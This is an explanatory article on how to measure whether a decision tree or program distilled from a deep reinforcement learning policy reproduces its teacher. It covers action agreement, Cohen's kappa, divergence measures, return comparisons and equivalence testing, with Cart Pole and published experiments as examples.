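# How to measure whether a tree or program reproduces a deep reinforcement learning policy

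## What a distilled policy is and why it has to be tested

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. Such networks can play video games and steer simulated robots, but people cannot tell from their thousands of numerical weights what they will do next or why. Researchers therefore copy the network's behaviour into a form that people can read, such as a decision tree, a set of rules or a short program. The network is called the *teacher*, the copy is the *surrogate*, and the copying is *distillation*. The surrogate's value depends on how closely it reproduces the teacher's behaviour, and it can match the teacher well in one respect and badly in another.

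### The pole-balancing task

This section explains its terms using *Cart Pole*, a small simulated task in Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments. A hinge with no motor joins a pole to a cart on a frictionless track. The pole starts upright, and the task is to keep it up by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force.

At every step the controller receives the *state*, which consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An *action* is one of the two pushes. An *episode* is one run of the task. It begins with all four numbers at random values between −0.05 and 0.05, and it ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. The 500-step limit is the horizon, H. An older version of the task stops at 200 steps, so 200 is the perfect score in some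 of the experiments below.

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every state; π_T is the teacher's and π_S the surrogate's. The *return* is the total reward from one episode. Cart Pole gives one point per step, so the return is the number of steps the episode lasted, up to 500. Because the starting state varies, evaluators average the return over many episodes to estimate the expected return, J(π). The formal definition in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) also includes a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, but evaluators of finished policies often drop it and report the plain sum.

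The *Q-function*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. When the pole is vertical and still, both pushes have nearly the same Q-value, because a competent policy recovers from either. When the pole leans 11 degrees and is falling, the wrong push can end the episode, so the policy earns no more points.

One more term matters for everything that follows. A policy's actions determine which states come up later, so each policy has its own *distribution of visited states*. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, build it up step by step. Let p_t(s) be the probability that the policy is in state s at step t. Then

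p_t(s) = Σ_s′ p_{t−1}(s′) · P(s′, π(s′), s)

where P(s′, π(s′), s) is the probability that the policy's action in the earlier state s′ leads to s. Averaging over the episode gives

d(s) = (1/H) · [p_0(s) + p_1(s) + … + p_{H−1}(s)].

The first formula depends on the policy π, so a different policy generally yields a different d. For example, a steady controller keeps the pole close to vertical and rarely lets it lean ten degrees, while a clumsy one often lets it lean that far shortly before failing. The teacher's distribution is d_T and the surrogate's is d_S. In practice, an evaluator approximates d by running the policy for many episodes and pooling the states.

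### Why and how researchers copy a network

One reason to distil a policy is to make its behaviour easier to verify. Bastani and colleagues, who developed the VIPER method, calculated how far a state in the video game Pong could be shifted before a controller changed its action. This took under three seconds per state for a tree with 769 nodes. For a network playing the same game, a specialised solver took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) lists further uses of readable policies, including detecting that a policy pursues a goal other than the intended one and identifying which inputs affect its actions. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020)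 cites both the need for safety guarantees and the limited processing power of small devices as reasons for distillation.

A tree can be trained from the start, without copying a network, but this is difficult. Standard training methods improve a network by making many tiny adjustments to its weights. A tree's output jumps when a state crosses a threshold, so those methods have no gradient to follow. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) gets around this problem and trains trees directly, with results competitive with distillation. A tree trained this way has no teacher, so there is no fidelity to measure.

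In the basic form of distillation, researchers run the teacher for many episodes and record the state and the teacher's chosen action at each step. They then fit the surrogate to these pairs as they would any classifier, with the state as input and the teacher's action as the correct label.

Dahlin and colleagues did this for the 200-step version of Cart Pole. Their teacher had 38,531 trainable parameters and scored 200 in each of 100 test episodes. They ran it for 750 episodes and discarded some of the data so that both actions appeared equally often, which left 148,452 pairs. They then grew the trees with standard software. At each node, the usual algorithm, CART, tests the available variables and thresholds and keeps the split that makes the actions within each of the two groups as uniform as possible. It usually measures this by the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ p_k², where p_k is the share of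 pairs in the group that carry action k. The impurity starts at 0.5 when both actions are equally common, and falls to 0.18 in a group where 90 per cent of the labels are "right". Splitting continues until the tree reaches a size limit, and each end point, or leaf, outputs the most common action among its pairs. The smallest tree to reach an average return of 200 had six parameters, from three splits with one variable and one threshold each.

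This fitting does not use the reward. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) states the aim as a formula, which defines the surrogate as the tree up to a chosen depth whose action differs from the teacher's in the fewest recorded pairs.

CART only approximates that minimum, because it chooses one split at a time and never revisits earlier ones. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that matching the teacher's labels will produce a good return. More elaborate methods add rounds in which the surrogate acts and the teacher labels the states the surrogate reaches, since these can differ from the states first recorded (covariate shift).

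### A controller small enough to read

A published Cart Pole rule with two splits shows what such a policy looks like. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) found it by evolutionary search over rules, without a teacher, but a distilled tree has the same form. Angles are in radians, and positive values mean the pole leans or turns to the right.

```
pole angle > -0.02 ?
├─ no:  push left
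└─ yes: turning speed > -0.30 ?
        ├─ no:  push left
        └─ yes: push right
```

The same policy as a program:

```python
def policy(position, velocity, angle, turning_speed):
    if angle > -0.02 and turning_speed > -0.30:
        return "right"
    return "left"
```

The rule earned the full 500 points in its test episodes, and a person can trace its decisions by hand. Suppose the angle is 0.03 and the turning speed is −0.50, meaning the pole leans slightly right but is swinging back left. The state passes the angle test but fails the speed test, so the cart goes left, which slows the swing.

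Vos and Verwer explain a Cart Pole tree with four leaves in the same path-by-path way. When the pole leans and turns to the same side, their tree pushes the cart to that side, much as the two-split rule does. When the pole leans one way and turns the other, their tree pushes in the direction of the lean. Both controllers balance the pole, but by that description their tree would push right in the state just traced, where the two-split rule pushes left.

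### Why a small copy cannot match everywhere

An ordinary decision tree compares one variable at a time with a threshold, so it divides the state space into boxes and assigns one action to each. A network's border between "left" and "right" can be slanted or curved. *EVOTER* (2022) gives a simple example, a one-line Cart Pole rule that compares 0.11 times the cart's velocity with 0.87 times the pole's angle. A four-level tree only approximates this rule and would need many more levels to match its accuracy.

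Adding splits to a tree can reduce its mismatch with the teacher slowly. If states are spread evenly over a square and the teacher's border runs along the diagonal, a tree can follow that border only as a staircase. With k evenly placed splits, the staircase leaves k + 1 small triangles on the wrong side, covering 1/(2(k + 1)) of the square in total. Three splits leave an eighth of the states mismatched. Reducing that share to 1 per cent takes 49 splits, even though the border is straight and there are only two dimensions.

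A real teacher network's policy can be too irregular for simple rules to copy exactly. In *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020) plotted a network's actions in Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. In one part of the plot, all three actions were mixed together, and separating them exactly would have required very complicated rules. They settled for a simpler policy that differed from the network in about 8.1 per cent of states but still reached the goal in 99.8 per cent of episodes.

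On harder tasks, a distilled tree loses more of the teacher's performance or has to be much larger. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled networks into trees of at most 1,024 leaves. On Cart Pole, the tree averaged 488 points against the teacher's 500, and they could prune a Cart Pole tree from eight leaves to six without losing performance. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree earned 5,023 against the teacher's 8,898. Bastani and colleagues came much closer to a different HalfCheetah teacher, with 4,014 against 4,189, but their tree had 9,757 nodes, far too many to read. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* have about 1,800 splits per agent at depth 15.

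A readable surrogate will usually differ from its teacher somewhere, and the kind of difference matters as much as the amount. When the task is to balance a pole on a cart, a different push may do no harm while the pole is upright but end the episode while it is falling. Some differences do not show in the score. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher balanced a pole with smoothly varying force, while its tree switched abruptly and rapidly between a handful of fixed force levels. The pole swung between two safe limits and stayed up, so the change would not show in a count of steps survived, but it would matter to an engineer choosing a motor for the cart.

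### What evaluators measure, and for what purpose

*Action agreement* is the share of states, drawn from a stated distribution, in which the surrogate and the teacher choose the same action. *Return parity* means that the surrogate's average return is within a stated margin of the teacher's. Evaluators can also run the surrogate and examine its behaviour in the states it reaches, for instance by measuring how often the teacher would have chosen the same action there.

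None of these can replace the others. Dahlin and colleagues point out that performance alone does not show how closely a surrogate matches its teacher. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) warns that high agreement does not imply strong performance.

The surrogate's purpose affects which measure should count most, although researchers disagree about how. A surrogate can control the system in place of the network. It can also explain the network, so that a person can read the tree to learn how the network chooses actions. Or it can be used for verification, where a solver checks whether the surrogate has a property such as never letting the pole fall.

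Researchers use the word *fidelity* for two unrelated tests. In the SILVER paper and in *ReShap* (2026), it means action agreement between a surrogate and its teacher. Cheng and colleagues describe a different use, for explanations that mark certain inputs or moments as important. The evaluator disturbs or removes whatever is marked, runs the network again and measures the drop in performance. If an explanation marked the pole's angle, for example, the evaluator would scramble the angle readings and see how much sooner the pole fell. For the same number of disturbed inputs or steps, a larger drop counts as higher fidelity. This second test involves no surrogate. In this report, fidelity means how closely a surrogate reproduces its teacher, always by a named measure.

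## Counting how often the two policies choose the same action

As a formula, action agreement under a state distribution d is

A_d(π_S, π_T) = E_{s∼d} [ 1{π_S(s) = π_T(s)} ]

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they differ. To estimate the expectation, an evaluator draws n states from d, feeds each to both policies and divides the number of matches by n. The idea predates deep reinforcement learning. Dahlin and colleagues cite a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, which defined fidelity as the probability that a classifier gives the same output as the neural network it came from.

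The percentage depends on the state distribution d, so it can't be interpreted unless the evaluator states d. Suppose two Cart Pole policies push the same way when the pole leans less than 5 degrees, and opposite ways when it leans further. On states spread evenly between −12 and 12 degrees, they agree in 5/12 of cases, or 42 per cent. If the pole leans more than 5 degrees in only 1 per cent of the teacher's steps, they agree on 99 per cent of the teacher's states.

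Published definitions often don't specify d. The formula in *ReShap* averages over S, the paper's symbol for the whole state space, but an Atari game has too many possible screens to list. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) is more exact and defines the disagreement rate, 1 − A_d, under two specific distributions. One comes from running the teacher with actions sampled from its own probabilities, and the other from running it with its most likely action at every step. Both discount each successive step by a factor of 0.99, so a visit at step 100 counts about 37 per cent as much as one at the start. The task is a small grid world in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. It has only 16,944 reachable states, so both rates can be calculated exactly, without sampling.

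### A uniform grid or the teacher's own states

An evaluator can set the state distribution d without running either policy by laying a uniform grid over the state space and counting every point once. Dahlin and colleagues used grids of 10,000 points for two tasks, with 100 values for each of Mountain Car's two state variables and ten for each of Cart Pole's four. A grid tests every surrogate on the same states and gives unusual states as much weight as common ones.

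The drawback of a grid is that it includes states no good policy reaches. The Cart Pole grid extended to the ends of the track and to the 12-degree limit, so it included states where the cart was about to run off the track and the pole was about to fall. Dahlin and colleagues acknowledge that their grid probably covered a wider range of states than the teacher or any other good controller would meet. Differences in those extra states can lower a surrogate's agreement score even though they never affect an episode.

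The same grid also covered too narrow a range of velocities. It limited both the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity to ±0.05, the range of their starting values. In the standard simulation, one push changes the cart's velocity by about 0.2 and the pole's angular velocity by about 0.3, so every policy leaves that range on its first step. The two-split Cart Pole rule described above tests whether the angular velocity exceeds −0.30. Every grid point passes that test, so the grid could not distinguish the rule from one that used only the angle. Dahlin and colleagues found that the agreement of ordinary trees hardly changed between depth 2 and depth 9, but any splits the deeper trees made at velocities outside ±0.05 could not have affected the score.

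Grids also become unmanageable as the number of variables grows. Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, has eight variables, so a grid with ten values per variable has 100 million points. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *ORCAID* that random sampling of the state space scales poorly too. For a racing game whose states are 96 × 96-pixel images, Dahlin and colleagues replaced the grid with recorded frames.

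Teacher-state agreement is measured on states recorded while the teacher acts, so it weights each kind of state by how often the teacher visits it. This removes most irrelevant states, but common situations dominate the score. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues observe that episodes visit some regions, such as those near the starting state, far more often than others. They even out their training data by grouping visited states into clusters, drawing cluster centres with equal probability and adding a little random noise. An evaluator could build a test set in the same way to give more weight to unusual states near the teacher's usual path. The score would then depend on the number of clusters and the amount of noise, so the evaluator should report both.

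Teacher states still omit situations that only the surrogate gets into, which is why some evaluators also measure surrogate-state agreement.

### When one action dominates

Agreement can also be high because the teacher nearly always chooses the same action. If the teacher picks "left" in 90 per cent of the test states, a surrogate that always outputs "left" reaches 90 per cent agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 to compare two human raters. Let q_T(a) and q_S(a) be the shares of test states in which the teacher and the surrogate choose action a. If the two chose independently but kept those shares, they would match with probability

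A_e = Σ_a q_T(a) · q_S(a)

and kappa is the part of the possible improvement over that level which the surrogate achieves:

κ = (A_d − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

The constant surrogate has A_e = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so its kappa is zero. The table compares this surrogate with one that picks each action as often as the teacher does and matches the teacher's choice in 94 per cent of states.

| Surrogate | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa | Teacher's "right" pushes matched |
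|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "left" | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| "Left" in 90% of states | 94% | 82% | 0.67 | 70% |

Agreement differs by only four points between a policy that has learned nothing about when to push right and one that gets most of those pushes correct. The last column is worth reporting for every action, because readers can't tell from kappa which action the surrogate misses.

Kappa is undefined when both policies always choose the same single action, because the formula becomes 0/0. In two of the Atari games in *ReShap*, for example, a teacher trained with the A2C algorithm always took the same action. Every surrogate matched it trivially, so the paper treats those results as uninformative.

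Another remedy is to test on equal numbers of states for each of the teacher's actions. With two actions, the constant surrogate then scores 50 per cent. But balancing the test set changes d, so the score no longer estimates how often the policies agree during the teacher's episodes.

### A power-grid controller

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, study a harder case, with 219 possible actions. Their teacher policy relieves overloaded lines in a simulated grid of 14 substations by changing how equipment connects to the substations' busbars. They trained it with PPO, a standard algorithm whose policies give a probability to each action, then distilled it both into a decision tree with 100 leaves and into a random forest of 100 larger trees that decide jointly.

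The data came only from stressed states, in which at least one line carried more than 85 per cent of its limit. For each state, Dmitruka and Freivalds drew three actions from the teacher's probabilities and used them as training labels, so the same state could have contradictory labels. They then measured how often each surrogate chose the teacher's most probable action. The tree did so in 78.3 per cent of test states and the forest in 63.3 per cent. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the forest averaged over the contradictory labels, while the smaller tree chose the dominant action.

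Top-3 agreement, which accepts a match anywhere among the three top-ranked actions, was 99.9 per cent for the tree and 93.8 per cent for the forest. This looser measure is easy to satisfy here because two of the 149 actions the teacher used in the stressed states dominated. Action 147 appeared about 2,700 times and action 67 about 1,540 times. Top-3 agreement can also count a match when the two policies would act differently, since a controller can carry out only one action at a time.

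One leaf of the tree covered 89.6 per cent of the samples and always output action 147. If it covers the same share of the test states, the tree chooses another action in at most 10.4 per cent of them. The tree agrees with the teacher in 78.3 per cent of test states, so both must choose action 147 in at least 67.9 per cent. A surrogate that always chose action 147 would therefore score at least 67.9 per cent, which is higher than the forest's score, and the tree's kappa could not exceed about 0.45.

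Low agreement did not visibly harm control. Over 100 test episodes, the tree earned an average reward of 5,584 and the forest 5,581, compared with 4,530 for the teacher. The two surrogates also survived for almost the same total number of steps, 472,802 and 472,804, despite the 15-point difference in agreement. Dmitruka and Freivalds compared the surrogates with an agent that never acts but not with one that always chooses action 147, so it is unclear how much the rest of the tree contributes.

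The agreement figures show that the tree usually reproduces the teacher's preferred action when the grid is under stress. They do not cover calmer states, or show whether the remaining 21.7 per cent contains the decisions that matter most. They also do not show that the two policies choose actions for the same reasons. Dmitruka and Freivalds scrambled the inputs one at a time and found that the teacher depended mainly on line loadings, while the tree depended mainly on which busbar each element was connected to.

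### Counting episodes, not just states

Consecutive states in an episode are nearly identical. Each step in Cart Pole lasts a fiftieth of a second, so the pole barely moves from one step to the next. If an evaluator shuffles all recorded states and sets aside a tenth for testing, most test states will closely resemble training states, and a surrogate can score well by memorising the training data. To avoid this, the evaluator should assign whole episodes to either training or testing.

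Dahlin and colleagues split their racing data at random by frame, into parts of 90 and 10 per cent. For the oval track they had 2,310 frames from ten episodes, and trees at least 16 levels deep reached near-perfect agreement on the held-out frames. Every episode began at the same point with the car at rest, so even a split by episode might have left very similar laps in both parts. A test on a track absent from the training data would have been more demanding. Dmitruka and Freivalds's power-grid data had three rows from each state, so a random split by row could have put the same state in both parts. They do not describe how they made the split.

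The measured agreement is also less certain than it would be if the states were independent. Suppose 100 episodes of 500 steps show 95 per cent agreement. Treating the 50,000 states as independent gives a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. If the matches within an episode have an average correlation ρ, the true standard error is larger by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of steps per episode. With ρ = 0.1, the factor is about seven, and the standard error rises to 0.7 points.

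The evaluator can account for ρ without knowing its value by bootstrapping over episodes. The evaluator draws 100 episodes at random from the 100 recorded, allowing repeats, recomputes the agreement, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form a confidence interval. Garrido-Merchán computes intervals for the return in this way, and the method also works for agreement. When episodes differ in length, the evaluator should pool the states of the drawn episodes each time. Averaging one percentage per episode would give a short failure the same weight as a long success, which would change d.

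Such an interval applies to only one teacher and one surrogate. Training either again can produce a different policy, so a claim about a distillation method requires several training runs. Garrido-Merchán used 15 teachers for most tasks, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used three teachers with three surrogates each.

### Continuous actions, probabilities and action values

Exact matching breaks down when actions are continuous. The teacher in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* could apply any force between −3 and 3, so its tree, with only a few force levels, would almost never output the identical number, however similar their behaviour. Evaluators therefore measure the size of the difference, usually by the mean squared error over M test states:

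MSE = (1/M) Σ (a_i − â_i)²

where a_i is the teacher's action and â_i the surrogate's. The value depends on the units, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues scale it by the range of outputs before comparing tasks. It also hides how the errors are distributed. An error of 0.1 at every step gives the same MSE as an error of 1 at one step in a hundred. The formula also serves as a training loss in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which notes that it does not distinguish high-value from low-value actions.

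The coefficient of determination, R², compares the squared error with that of a constant guess:

R² = 1 − Σ (a_i − â_i)² / Σ (a_i − ā)²

where ā is the teacher's average action. A perfect copy scores 1 and a surrogate that always outputs ā scores 0, so R² has a built-in baseline much as kappa does. It can look poor when the teacher barely varies its action, because even tiny errors are then large by comparison. *DreamTest* (2026) reports R² for neural models that imitate an agent and its surroundings in order to find situations where the agent fails. The scores were 0.82 for a parking task, 0.79 for a simulated humanoid and 0.64 for a car steered from camera images. That was accurate enough for ranking likely failures, but a surrogate meant to drive the car would have to meet a different standard.

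Some teachers output a probability for each action. An evaluator can compare only the most likely actions, but this discards the other probability information, which *total variation distance* retains. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) defines this distance for a single state as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities, then averages it over a chosen d. If both policies are deterministic, the distance in each state is 0 or 1, and the average is 1 − A_d.

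The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is a common alternative:

KL(π_T ‖ π_S) = Σ_a π_T(a|s) · log [ π_T(a|s) / π_S(a|s) ]

The KL divergence between the teacher's and the surrogate's action probabilities is zero when the probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. It is infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to an action the teacher sometimes takes, for example because a tree leaf allows only one action.

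Total variation distance and KL divergence can give the opposite result from checking whether the two policies' most likely actions match. Suppose the teacher chooses left with probability 0.51 and the surrogate with probability 0.49. Their most likely actions differ, but the total variation distance is only 0.02 and the KL divergence is about 0.0008. If the probabilities are instead 0.99 for the teacher and 0.51 for the surrogate, their most likely actions match, but the distance is 0.48 and the divergence is about 0.62.

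The choice of d matters just as much here. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) compares surrogates trained on states from the teacher's episodes with surrogates trained on states from their own episodes. Training on the teacher's states did better only when the measure was KL divergence along the teacher's episodes. On states spread uniformly, surrogates trained on their own states matched the teacher much more closely.

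A surrogate can also predict the value of each action instead of choosing one. In *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues fit trees to the teacher's *advantages*, Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected return from s under the teacher's policy, and measure fidelity by the prediction error. A small error does not guarantee the same decision. If the teacher values two actions at 10.0 and 9.9 and the surrogate values them at 9.9 and 10.0, each prediction is off by only 0.1 but the preferred action changes. If the surrogate's values are 15.0 and 14.9, each is off by 5.0 but the preferred action stays the same. Subtracting V(s) removes a shift shared by all actions, but small errors can still reverse a close ranking.

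### Near-ties between actions

Many of the disagreements counted by plain action agreement occur where two actions are almost equally good. In a grid world with no obstacles, an agent whose goal lies three cells up and three to the right needs six moves, in any order. A teacher that goes up first and a surrogate that goes right first disagree at the start but reach the goal at the same time. Garrido-Merchán says that disagreements between nearly equivalent actions do almost no harm.

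Neural networks show the same instability between training updates. Schaul and colleagues studied DQN, which learns Q-values and picks the action with the highest one. On Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10 per cent of states. Late in training, when performance had stopped changing, the figure was still around 5 per cent, so two successive versions of a network could perform equally well but agree in only 95 per cent of states. A surrogate held to 99 per cent agreement would have to match such a network more closely than the network's own next version does.

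The chosen action changed more often when the gap between the best and second-best Q-values was small, and a training method that widened the gap made these changes less frequent. But Schaul and colleagues also found that most changes were not between actions with identical effects. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a disagreement is harmless and has to check the values.

If the teacher has a Q-function, the evaluator can count the surrogate's action as acceptable whenever its Q-value is within a small margin δ of the best. Reporting this figure beside exact agreement shows how many mismatches are between actions with nearly equal Q-values. The margin should be fixed in advance, because a large enough δ makes any surrogate look faithful. Exact ties also need a fixed rule, and Garrido-Merchán always takes the first of the tied actions in a set order. The evaluator can also weight each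 disagreement by how much return it loses.

Teachers trained with PPO normally provide action probabilities but not Q-values. A 51–49 split between two actions means the teacher has no strong preference, but one of them may still lead to a much lower return.

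## Comparing the returns the two policies earn

Return measures the outcome of a surrogate's choices, whatever those choices were. Researchers report it as the surrogate's average return J(π_S), as the difference from the teacher's average return, J(π_S) − J(π_T), or as the ratio J(π_S) / J(π_T), usually written as a percentage.

The surrogate's return alone can show that it does the task well, but not that it matches its teacher. Researchers often compare the return with a score at which they consider the task solved, which Kohler and colleagues put at 3,000 for HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah tree that Ringer and Tokic distilled would easily exceed that score, although it earned little more than half its teacher's return.

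### Why ratios mislead

The table shows average returns from Ringer and Tokic's experiments, with the difference and the ratio calculated from them.

| Task | Teacher | Tree | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 | −3,875 | 56% |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 | −2,102 | 46% |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 | +84 | 156% |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 | 0 | 100% |
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 | −2 | 102% |
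| Pendulum | −174 | −207 | −33 | 119% |

In Pendulum, the policy loses points whenever the pendulum is away from upright, so returns are negative. The tree did worse than its teacher, but dividing the tree's return by the teacher's gives 119 per cent, which looks like an improvement.

The ratio also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Every Pendulum episode lasts 200 steps, so adding 2 points to each step's reward would raise both returns by 400 without changing how either policy behaves. The returns would become 226 and 193, and the difference would still be −33, but the ratio would fall from 119 to 85 per cent. Adding 1 point per step instead would give returns of 26 and −7 and a meaningless ratio of −27 per cent.

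Kohler and colleagues avoid this by placing each return on a scale between a random policy and the teacher:

normalised return = (J(π_S) − J_random) / (J(π_T) − J_random)

A random policy scores 0 and the teacher scores 1. If random actions earned −1,200 in Pendulum, the tree would score 993/1,026, or about 0.97, and adding a constant to the reward at every step would not change that score. The formula is still unreliable when the teacher is barely better than random, because the denominator is then close to zero.

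### Falling short of the teacher and beating it

The HalfCheetah tree earned a return 44 per cent lower than its teacher's, which Ringer and Tokic attribute to the limit of 1,024 leaves. In Lunar Lander the tree earned 84 points more than its teacher. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better, but they did not test this.

A test of fidelity has to count a higher return than the network's as a mismatch, as well as a lower one, because two identical policies have the same expected return. Someone who needs a working lander would prefer the tree, because it scores above the 200 points at which Gymnasium counts the task as solved and the network doesn't. But the tree lands well, so it would reveal little about why the network falls short.

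Kohler and colleagues studied about 40,000 distilled policies, including linear formulas, decision trees, trees that test weighted sums of variables, and very small networks. On classic control tasks such as Cart Pole, the distilled policies almost always matched their teachers. On simulated robots and on Atari games described by object positions, even the best distillation method fell short of the teachers on average. Some fairly readable programs solved Pong and HalfCheetah, but none solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 state variables. The type of program with the best trade-off between readability and return varied by task, and was a small network in Lunar Lander and a tree in Pong.

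Kohler and colleagues compared distillation methods using interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. A method that sometimes produces a useless surrogate can therefore still score well.

They then picked the best policy of each type and ran it for 100 new episodes. The new episodes matter because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. If 100 equally good surrogates each have an average return with a standard error of 5 points, the highest average will typically be about 12 points above the surrogates' true average.

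### Parity needs a margin chosen in advance

Suppose each policy's return has a standard deviation of 50 across episodes, and the evaluator runs each policy for 100 episodes. The standard error of the difference is √(50²/100 + 50²/100), or about 7.1, so the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 14 points either side of the observed difference. If the surrogate earns 10 points less than the teacher on average, a standard significance test will fail to detect the difference about 70 per cent of the time.

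A non-significant difference is therefore not evidence of parity. Running fewer episodes makes a real difference harder to detect. With only ten per policy, the interval would widen to about ±44 points, and even a poor surrogate could show no significant difference.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe a test whose null hypothesis is that the returns differ by at least a margin ε. The evaluator chooses ε before the experiment as the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and declares parity only if two one-sided tests reject both a loss and a gain of that size or larger. At the usual 5 per cent error rate, this is equivalent to computing a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference and checking that the whole interval lies between −ε and +ε.

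In the example, the 90 per cent interval extends 11.6 points either side. With a margin of 10 points, 100 episodes per policy could not establish parity even if the two averages came out identical. Knopov and Shvai's formula gives the number needed for an 80 per cent chance of success when the true difference is zero:

n ≥ 2σ² (1.645 + 1.282)² / ε²

With σ = 50 and ε = 10, the comparison requires 429 episodes per policy. Halving the margin to 5 quadruples the number to 1,713. If the policies' true mean returns differ by 5 points, showing that they are within 10 points of each other takes about 1,240 episodes per policy.

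Knopov and Shvai developed the formula for training runs. They had compared two training methods using two runs of each. The accuracy scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were within 0.006 of each other, but the test could not confirm equivalence within 0.01. They later calculated that it had only about a 3 per cent chance of doing so, and that they would have needed 12 runs per method. For claims about a distillation method, n is likewise the number of training runs, not episodes.

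The margin has to reflect what matters in the task. In *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026), a simulated robot steers around obstacles using one of several learned models of its surroundings. The margin was 1.0 reward unit, about a quarter of the typical range. Two versions, with average returns of −1.97 and −2.54, passed as equivalent, but one collided in 12 per cent of its 200 episodes and the other in 18 per cent. That is too few episodes to tell whether the collision rates really differ, and the equivalence result does not rule out a difference. An evaluator who cares about collisions should therefore set a separate margin for them.

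Ringer and Tokic use a looser rule when they prune their trees. They accept a smaller tree if its average return is not below the reference by more than a preset tolerance, and call this a non-inferiority test. They define the tolerance as a fraction of the return's absolute value, so it also works for negative returns. But the rule compares averages without a confidence interval, so a tree can pass because of a lucky set of episodes. The reference also comes from earlier trees instead of the network, so the test cannot show that a tree performs as well as the network.

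### Using the same starting states

Much of the variation in return comes from the starting state and from random events in the environment. An evaluator can remove some of it by running both policies from the same starts with the same random numbers, then averaging the difference within each pair. If both policies have standard deviation σ and their paired returns have correlation ρ, the variance of the average difference over n pairs is

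2σ² (1 − ρ) / n

With σ = 50, n = 100 and ρ = 0.9, pairing narrows the 95 per cent interval from ±14 to about ±4.4 points, which is narrow enough to detect a 10-point gap. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 when comparing tax policies in a simulated economy. Pairing gives no benefit when the correlation is zero and makes the estimate less precise when it is negative. Two controllers that soon move into different states may have only weakly correlated returns, so the evaluator should calculate ρ from the data instead of assuming a value.

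Setting one random seed for the whole program does not guarantee that both policies begin from the same starting states. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that one agent can draw more random numbers than the other, so the shared generator is at a different position when the environment picks a starting state. A teacher that samples its actions draws random numbers at every step, while a decision tree draws none. Giving the environment its own generator and resetting it to a listed seed before each episode fixes this.

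*When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026) combines pairing with an equivalence test. It examines whether robot-control models that normally refine each action over several steps work as well with a single step. The two versions started from matched conditions, and the equivalence margin for success rates was 3 percentage points. Of 36 comparisons in simulation, 23 established equivalence, six favoured one version and seven were inconclusive. In one inconclusive comparison, the success rates were 71 and 70 per cent, but the interval for the difference, −1 to +3 points, reached the margin.

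### Ceilings and cutoffs

In an easy task, many different policies earn the maximum return. Dahlin and colleagues trained ordinary trees of depth 2 to 9 on the 200-step version of Cart Pole, and all except the depth-3 tree averaged the full 200 points, as the teacher did. The depth-2 tree, with three splits, therefore earned the same return as much larger trees. When two policies earn the maximum in every episode, the observed difference and its standard error are both zero, so they pass an equivalence test with any margin. This result is correct for that task but does not show which policy would balance the pole for longer or recover from a harder push.

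A time limit can also hide failures. In Mountain Car, the reward is −1 for each step until the car reaches the goal. Suppose a teacher always reaches the goal in 100 steps, while its surrogate does so in 95 per cent of episodes and gets stuck in the rest. With a limit of 200 steps, the surrogate's average return is −105, close to the teacher's −100. With a limit of 10,000 steps, it is −595. Patterson and colleagues ran one learning algorithm in Mountain Car with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, and found that the shorter limits made average performance look better and reduced the apparent variation.

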